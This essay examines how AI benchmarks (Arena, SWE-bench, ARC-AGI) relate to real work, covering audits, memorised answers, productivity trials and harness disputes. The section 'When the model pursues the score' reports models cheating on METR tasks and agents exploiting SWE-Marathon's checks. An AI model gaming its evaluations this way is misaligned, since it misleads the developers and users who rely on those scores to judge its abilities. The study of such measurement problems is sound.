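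Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendations to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many other variants a company tried when they see a new entry.

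In October 2026, new models were still joining the leaderboard on most days. By then Arena had separate rankings for text, coding, search, images and video. In June it had added Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks. Agent Arena considers people's votes and also their behaviour, such as whether they download the files a model produces or ask it to try again.

Some of the new measures also had problems. Until 30 September, Agent Arena's score for steerability, or how well a model follows a user's directions, counted only whether the model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena now scores every turn it can judge in a conversation.

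## SWE-bench: from passing tests to useful software work

A computer can check whether a program works by running it, so a software benchmark doesn't have to rely on voters' preferences. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether language models can fix real bugs in real programs. At first the best model fixed 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the record was 80.9% on a smaller, cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Programming is also paid work that leaves detailed records, so researchers can compare the scores with what developers get done. Their findings range from a slowdown to a doubling of one measure of output.

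### From a bug report to a score

In one task, a user of Django, a toolkit for building websites, reports that its login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it was before the repair, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass every one of a set of hidden tests. Some of these fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The human developer's repair was two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.

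*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer proposes a change to such a project by submitting a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average repair is 33 lines long.

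Claude 2 scored the 1.96%, which partly reflects a poor harness. The codebases were too long for the models to read, so a keyword search picked the files to show them. At the setting where Claude 2 did best, the search found none of the right files in about 65% of tasks. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Later harnesses let a model search the code, run it and revise its patch. One of the first, SWE-agent, reached 12.5%, as Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro*.

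In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks left after software engineers reviewed 1,699 and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. It became the standard measure of coding ability. The 80.9% comes from this set, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude 2's score on the original one. Many of the tasks are also small. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines.

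### Unfair tests and remembered answers

After the record score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in six months, OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

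The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation. For example, one user asked that a diagram-drawing tool show the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a model could add the feature correctly under another name and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

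If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest score anyone could honestly get on Verified would be 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the record of 80.9%. This limit is rough because the engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and a strict test may still accept some correct patches.

A model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced that setting. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on Verified, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months.

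OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair to Django's login code from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and repair from only the task's identification number.

These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the answers. They are weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, because the questioning didn't measure how many points each model gained from memory. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to play down a test on which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But it found the same problem in its own model and stopped reporting its own scores.

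### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 codebases. Every repair changes at least ten lines, and the average repair changes 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, they chose public code whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on, and bought private code from startups. They released 731 of the public-code tasks and kept 858 similar ones secret to check for overfitting later. For the 276 tasks from startups, they published the scores but not the tasks.

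They also told the model which behaviour and function names the tests expected, to try to prevent unfair failures. Without this information, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Some of that drop came from tests rejecting valid patches and some from the model having less information, but the experiment can't separate the two.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes the gain look larger than it was, because it comes from GPT-5 on a medium setting, limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. In another set of results, for which Deng and colleagues mention no cost limit, GPT-5 on a high setting scored 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the gain is still nearly 37 points.

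OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them in detail, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

In 4% to 9% of the tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Most of the other faults were likely to make good patches fail. Even by the lower count, these faults affected about 23% of the tasks, so the maximum score would be about 77% if they made passing impossible. The top score was higher than that, so the model must have passed some of these tasks anyway. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, as a good programmer sometimes can, or reproduced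 them from memory. OpenAI found less contamination in this benchmark than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can reject a patch even when it passes fair tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

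METR used that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. If they would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, the models' merge rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some broke other code or did not fix the reported fault.

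The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a pull request after comments, and the human patches in the study had already been revised this way. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. It also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result disappeared when it counted only the models that had held the record.

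METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly failed patches than one might expect from OpenAI's audit. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. But OpenAI's engineers assessed whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, many of which probably had real faults even where the tests were unfair. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

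### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of AI tools in ordinary work. Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs they wanted to do on large open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each job, whether the developer could use AI. Because the jobs were listed before this decision, developers could not look more productive by splitting a job into smaller ones.

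The developers took 19% longer on jobs when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Leading models were already solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, since the developers knew their code unusually well and the projects had high standards. The trial is stronger evidence that developers' own estimates of the benefit are unreliable than that AI slows developers in general.

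In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back jobs they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time any one job. METR (2026) concludes in a progress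 report that the newer models probably do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable.

### Doubling the number of pull requests

Studies of company records avoid the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

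The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at adoption and kept growing with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The estimated gain was 50% under the strictest controls for company-wide changes over time.

He and his colleagues found that the pull requests got larger, and a greater share of them added features or fixed bugs. This is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest, since an engineer can meet a target for pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

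The downside appeared in code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but people may also notice fewer faults when they review less carefully.

The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The company also saw little gain in its older codebases. METR's first trial took place in old, large projects, which makes its slowdown easier to reconcile with this company's doubling.

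### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI with similar developers who had not and comparing their activity. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

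The gains shrank as the work got closer to users. Developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that human work elsewhere in the process limits the benefit. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a lot of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simple version of the standard formula shows how strong that limit can be. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1 and counting equally:

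output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent −3 (1 − 1/0.25). If coding rises by 180%, so that *C* is 2.8, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited coding it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

The flat total for app use is weaker evidence about the value of the new software. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one without raising the total. Programs that companies write for their own staff wouldn't appear in an app marketplace.

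### Paid work outside programming

Two other benchmarks use paid work from many occupations, and their first results differed widely. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and reviewers compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

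The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animations and games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on each project. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

The gap probably has several causes. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took about 29 and often required several kinds of file. A GDPval result can also beat the professional's version without being good enough to use, because that version may have faults too. Both sets of results come from systems that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how much the choice of task and scoring matters than of what agents can do now.

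### When the model pursues the score

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put coding scores on a more meaningful scale. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model works for two hours or can do any two-hour job.

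In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR did not consider these figures robust, and its tasks are too short to reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours.

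The result therefore changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether cheating counts as success. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, so treating it as failure is more sensible for anyone who needs the work done. But that may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

People worked to raise scores on ImageNet and Chatbot Arena, but here the model itself did so during the test. Reinforcement learning can encourage this behavior if the checker sometimes rewards incorrect solutions.

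GPT-5.6 Sol is not an isolated case. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested frontier agents on 20 very long technical tasks, with attempts averaging 27 million tokens. The agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the test or its surroundings. The benchmark included several layers of checks to stop such attempts from earning credit. Without those checks, a less trustworthy agent could get a higher score.

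### Why the scores and the work differ

Defective tests explain less of the gap than the audits might suggest. A test that rejects good patches makes a model look worse than it is, so repairing it would raise the score and widen the gap. Only tests that accept bad work can explain why a high score doesn't translate into useful software. Some tests do accept bad work. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. METR's maintainers also found patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault, but many of their other objections were about style, which tests of behaviour don't measure.

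Researchers could settle how much the tests contribute to the gap between passing and merging by repairing them, rerunning the same patches and asking maintainers to judge the ones that pass. If the gap closed, the tests had caused it. The repairs would have to address wrongful failures as well as wrongful passes. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks from another agent benchmark that no model had honestly solved. For 14 of them, the task author's solution failed too. Only 78 passed all the checks, and for 53 of those the researchers had only one successful run of the author's solution as evidence.

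Missing context is a better explanation for the rejected patches. A maintainer knows which conventions matter and what the project will need next year, and much of this isn't in the bug report. To test this, researchers could give a model the project's conventions and let it revise its patches in response to comments, as people do. They would also need to record how long maintainers spend on each patch, because one that takes an hour to correct may be no help to someone who could have written it in 40 minutes.

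The effort of reviewing code is a separate problem. It can explain why 180% more commits led to only 30% more releases, but not why METR's maintainers rejected patches they were paid to review. A company could test whether review is holding back releases by randomly giving some teams more reviewers, keeping the AI tools the same for every team, and checking whether releases rise much faster in the teams with more reviewers.

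It also takes time to learn new tools. The 12% gain that He and colleagues found at adoption, which grew over the following months, fits this explanation well. But two much stronger Claude models came out in those months, and the records don't include which model each person used. Random assignment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give the same model and the same jobs to newcomers and to people with a year's practice. If the newcomers did as well, that would mean most of the growth came from better models.

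In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said he was puzzled that models could do so well on difficult evaluations and still make elementary mistakes. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with evaluations in mind because they want good scores at launch, and that the resulting skills carry over poorly to other work.

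This would be practice for the test, as with GSM8K. It could explain the rapid climb in SWE-bench Pro scores, but so could a real improvement in programming. Companies rarely disclose their training tasks, so outsiders can't check the suggestion directly.

Comparing models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks with their scores on its 858 secret ones could help answer part of the question. A model that did much better on the public tasks had probably learned something specific to them. Equal scores would make that less likely, but they wouldn't refute Sutskever, because a model trained on thousands of similar repairs should do well on both sets. If he is right, models should do worse on equally difficult work that looks unlike any benchmark, such as deciding which of a project's faults are worth repairing. To check this, researchers would need to choose the work before the models' developers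 knew about it, and have experienced people judge the results.

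## ARC-AGI: a benchmark designed to measure the learning of new tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle benchmarks designed to measure how efficiently a system learns tasks it has never practised. A high score on SWE-bench may come from training on thousands of similar repairs, and outsiders can't tell how much of the score is due to that training. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by giving every puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) its own rule. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version and about a year on the second. They reached the top of the third in less than six months, but only when testers let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

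### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet rejected skill at particular tasks as a measure of intelligence because developers with unlimited knowledge or data to give a system can make it as skilled as they like, according to *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation he later set up with Mike Knoop to run the benchmarks. Deep Blue's designers made it good at chess by specifying thousands of patterns by hand, and AlphaZero's did so by having it play millions of games against itself.

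Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills. *ARCLE* (2024) reproduces his full formula, which has this fraction at its centre:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are how much of the solution the system had before it began to learn. *Experience* is how much relevant information it took in while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the final task the training left unexplained, so it is zero if the test only repeats the training. The formula averages the fraction over the courses of training that could produce the required skill, then over a range of tasks, weighting some skills more than others.

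Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs experience of 5.9, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 5.9), or 0.1. A leaderboard would rank them equally, but Chollet's measure gives the first system a score 20 times higher because it needed less experience. The formula does not include computing power, so a system is not penalised for spending a week processing three examples.

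Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them using the shortest possible program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. ARC controls them instead. It limits experience by giving only a few examples, and it tries to equalise priors by requiring only ideas that young children have, such as objects and symmetry. It uses a different rule for each puzzle to keep generalisation difficulty high.

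### One puzzle

Here is a small puzzle in the ARC style. Letters stand for blue, red and green squares, and dots for empty ones.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     B . . R R     . . G G G     R R . R R
          B . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
          B . . . .     B . B . .     . G . . .
          B . . . .     B . B . .     . G G . .

Output    B . . . .     . . G G G     ?
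          B . . . .     . . . . .
          B . . . .     . . . . .
          B . . . .     . . . . .
```

Several rules fit the first example: keep the blue squares, keep the most common colour, keep the tallest object or keep the largest object. Only the last rule fits the second example, where blue is the most common colour and its objects are taller, but they disappear. In the test grid, four squares are red and three are green, but the red ones form two separate pairs. The green object is therefore the largest, so the answer is to erase the red squares.

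Real ARC grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every square is right. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people got 97% and 98% of that version's private test puzzles right.

### From program search to o3

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC contest, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out an object, until one reproduced the examples. This works for simple rules, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added step. With 100 operations, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. The programmers had also supplied the concepts,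 so much of the program's skill came from priors.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that basic brute-force program search could have scored 49% as early as 2020, which is higher than the winning score. If so, a system could solve nearly half the puzzles without the kind of learning that Chollet wanted to detect.

Language models did worse. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Pretraining had improved enormously in between, and scores on most other benchmarks had risen with it.

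A technique called test-time training helped raise the record on the private puzzles from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. Before answering a puzzle, the system makes more examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the ones given, then briefly trains its network on the full set. Rotation and reflection produce eight versions of each example, counting the original, so three examples become 24 before any recolouring. The system then resets the network to its earlier state for the next puzzle. This is closer to Chollet's idea of learning than program search is, because the network changes in response to the new puzzle.

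In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't publish these puzzles but sends them to companies' models for testing. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models."

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize provides those for training, and the private puzzles have different rules, so this was not contamination. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 trained without the public puzzles for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gain came from a general improvement in reasoning.

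### ARC-AGI-2 and the return of practice

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but a puzzle may combine several rules or give a symbol a meaning that applies only in that puzzle. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The best model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and 14 months later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Many of the best systems of 2025 used what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. A model proposes a program or a written rule, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to revise it and repeats. This is hill-climbing on a single puzzle, where the score is the number of examples reproduced. The loop can overfit by finding a rule that fits all the examples but fails on the test grid.

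The winner of the 2025 contest, from Nvidia, scored 24% using a small model, test-time training and many artificial practice puzzles. Contestants could spend only about $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, so this score isn't comparable with frontier models' scores.

ARC Prize doubts that later scores on its first two benchmarks fully reflect an ability to learn new tasks. It suspects that frontier models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, because a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of practice puzzles, a model will often have seen something similar to a private test puzzle. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those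 numbers.

That is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, which is widely available online. It doesn't show that Google trained the model to do well on the benchmark, or how much the familiarity raised its score. A model that recognises the colour code still has to work out the rule for each new task.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much smaller system, a 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles after four hours on one graphics processor. That is almost the same percentage as o3 got on the semi-private set, though the network can't process language. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. The designers built the network around grids and multiplied its practice examples, which is what Chollet means by "buying" skill, and they present it as a specialist. Because a specialist can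 score this well, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is no longer much evidence of breadth.

*PotARCin* (2026) instead questions whether a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. The taxi networks had a similar weakness, since some produced correct routes but failed after one detour.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with simple turn-based video games, played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

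The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, they tried to write one program that solved two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. If they succeeded, the games were too similar.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as demonstrations and keeps 55 semi-private for testing companies' models. The other 55 are fully private and used only for its contest, where entrants submit their code. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that practice on the public set helps less.

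A player's score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A model that beats the baseline earns slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level is worth five times as much as the first. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

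To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after about five times as many actions as a human takes, so the lowest score for a completed level is around 4%. A model that completed every level at that pace would score about 4% overall. Scores below 1% therefore mean that a model did not complete most levels.

The squaring makes progress look faster once models can finish levels. A model that completes every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline scores about 8%, and halving its actions raises its score to about 31%. *momom2's Shortform* argues that the formula penalizes below-human play too heavily and that the human baseline is noisy.

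That baseline comes from testing each game on ten members of the public. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline also reflects only people who completed the level. At launch it was the second-best player's result out of the ten, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. ARC Prize later switched to the result of a player near the middle of those who finished. OpenAI has estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

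### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table gives the main scores so far. The column for games matters because the public set is easier.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised figure from April | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test in July | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
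| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test in July | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two figures on 28 October.

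### The harness dispute

ARC Prize launched the benchmark with a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of engineers who built software to help it. The model received a short prompt saying that it was playing a game and should win, and it had no tools except any that ran behind the developer's interface.

An experiment with Duke University supported this policy. While working on three of the public games, researchers there built a harness that let a model write Python code to search and analyse its record of past moves. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on the game BP35.

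The harness's help was very uneven, but familiarity with the games may not explain why it worked on TR87 and failed on BP35. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize likewise concluded that success on games seen in advance did not carry over to unseen ones. But ARC Prize's paper doesn't list TR87 among the three games the harness was built on, and it says the researchers had no access to the full public set at the time. If TR87 was new to them too, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another.

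In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the plain harness handicapped its models in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the board has 4,096 squares, so about 42 pictures would fill that space even without notes, and some levels take a person around 50 moves.

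OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarised older history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is based on comparing that 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games. If the settings had also roughly tripled Sol's semi-private score, it would have reached about 23%, still below Opus 5. This is a rough guess, and Opus 5 might also have gained from different settings. OpenAI had good evidence that the 7.8% score understated Sol's ability, but not that Sol was better than Opus 5.

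Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In a statement added to The Decoder's article, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were still off limits, but that general settings a company offers to all its customers were acceptable if the testers reported them and the cost. He admitted that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue."

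By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. Astra did better with the adapter and cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort, rising from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. It scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. If that setting left little hidden reasoning to preserve, a good record of earlier moves may have mattered as much as saved reasoning.

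Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. ARC Prize's results include both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Picking the higher one is the same kind of selection as publishing only the best of many Arena scores, but here it added only 1.3 points.

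The adapter's score is better for comparing models with people. Human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and they would have done badly without that memory. The adapter also contains no information about the games, unlike a harness hand-built for some of them. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models with each other because every company's model is tested under the same conditions, although those conditions may suit some models better than others.

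Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is a very large gain. Much of the press instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness.

The line between a model and its harness will probably keep moving. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from external harnesses to be built into models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by asking it to reason in steps. momom2 compares the ban on harnesses to a ban on chain of thought. The comparison works for general memory aids but not for instructions for winning a particular kind of game.

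### Better reasoning or targeted practice?

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's record in July to better logical reasoning. The model translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Astra went further by turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the board and plan its moves.

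A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it chose its moves. The small number of moves is stronger evidence, because a player unfamiliar with a game has to use extra moves to learn how it works. A model that beats most people at a game it has never seen must have worked out the rules quickly or learned something useful beforehand.

Some people suspect that prior knowledge explains Opus 5's gain. It was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones, and the company has not explained the gain. ARC Prize had argued in its paper that reasoning models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a subject and an exact check on their answers. Anyone who can build hundreds of similar games can supply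 both, since a win can be detected automatically.

The main evidence for this suspicion comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

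The model stated the rules before its first move, when it had no results to learn from, so it must have recognised the type of game from the opening screen. People do this too with a new platform game, but in Chollet's formula it counts as priors, which lower the measure of intelligence.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics can't test novelty, and that one poor result on an unusual game may mean nothing. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress in coding, where developers first saturated simple tests and then, with more varied practice, produced tools that programmers use.

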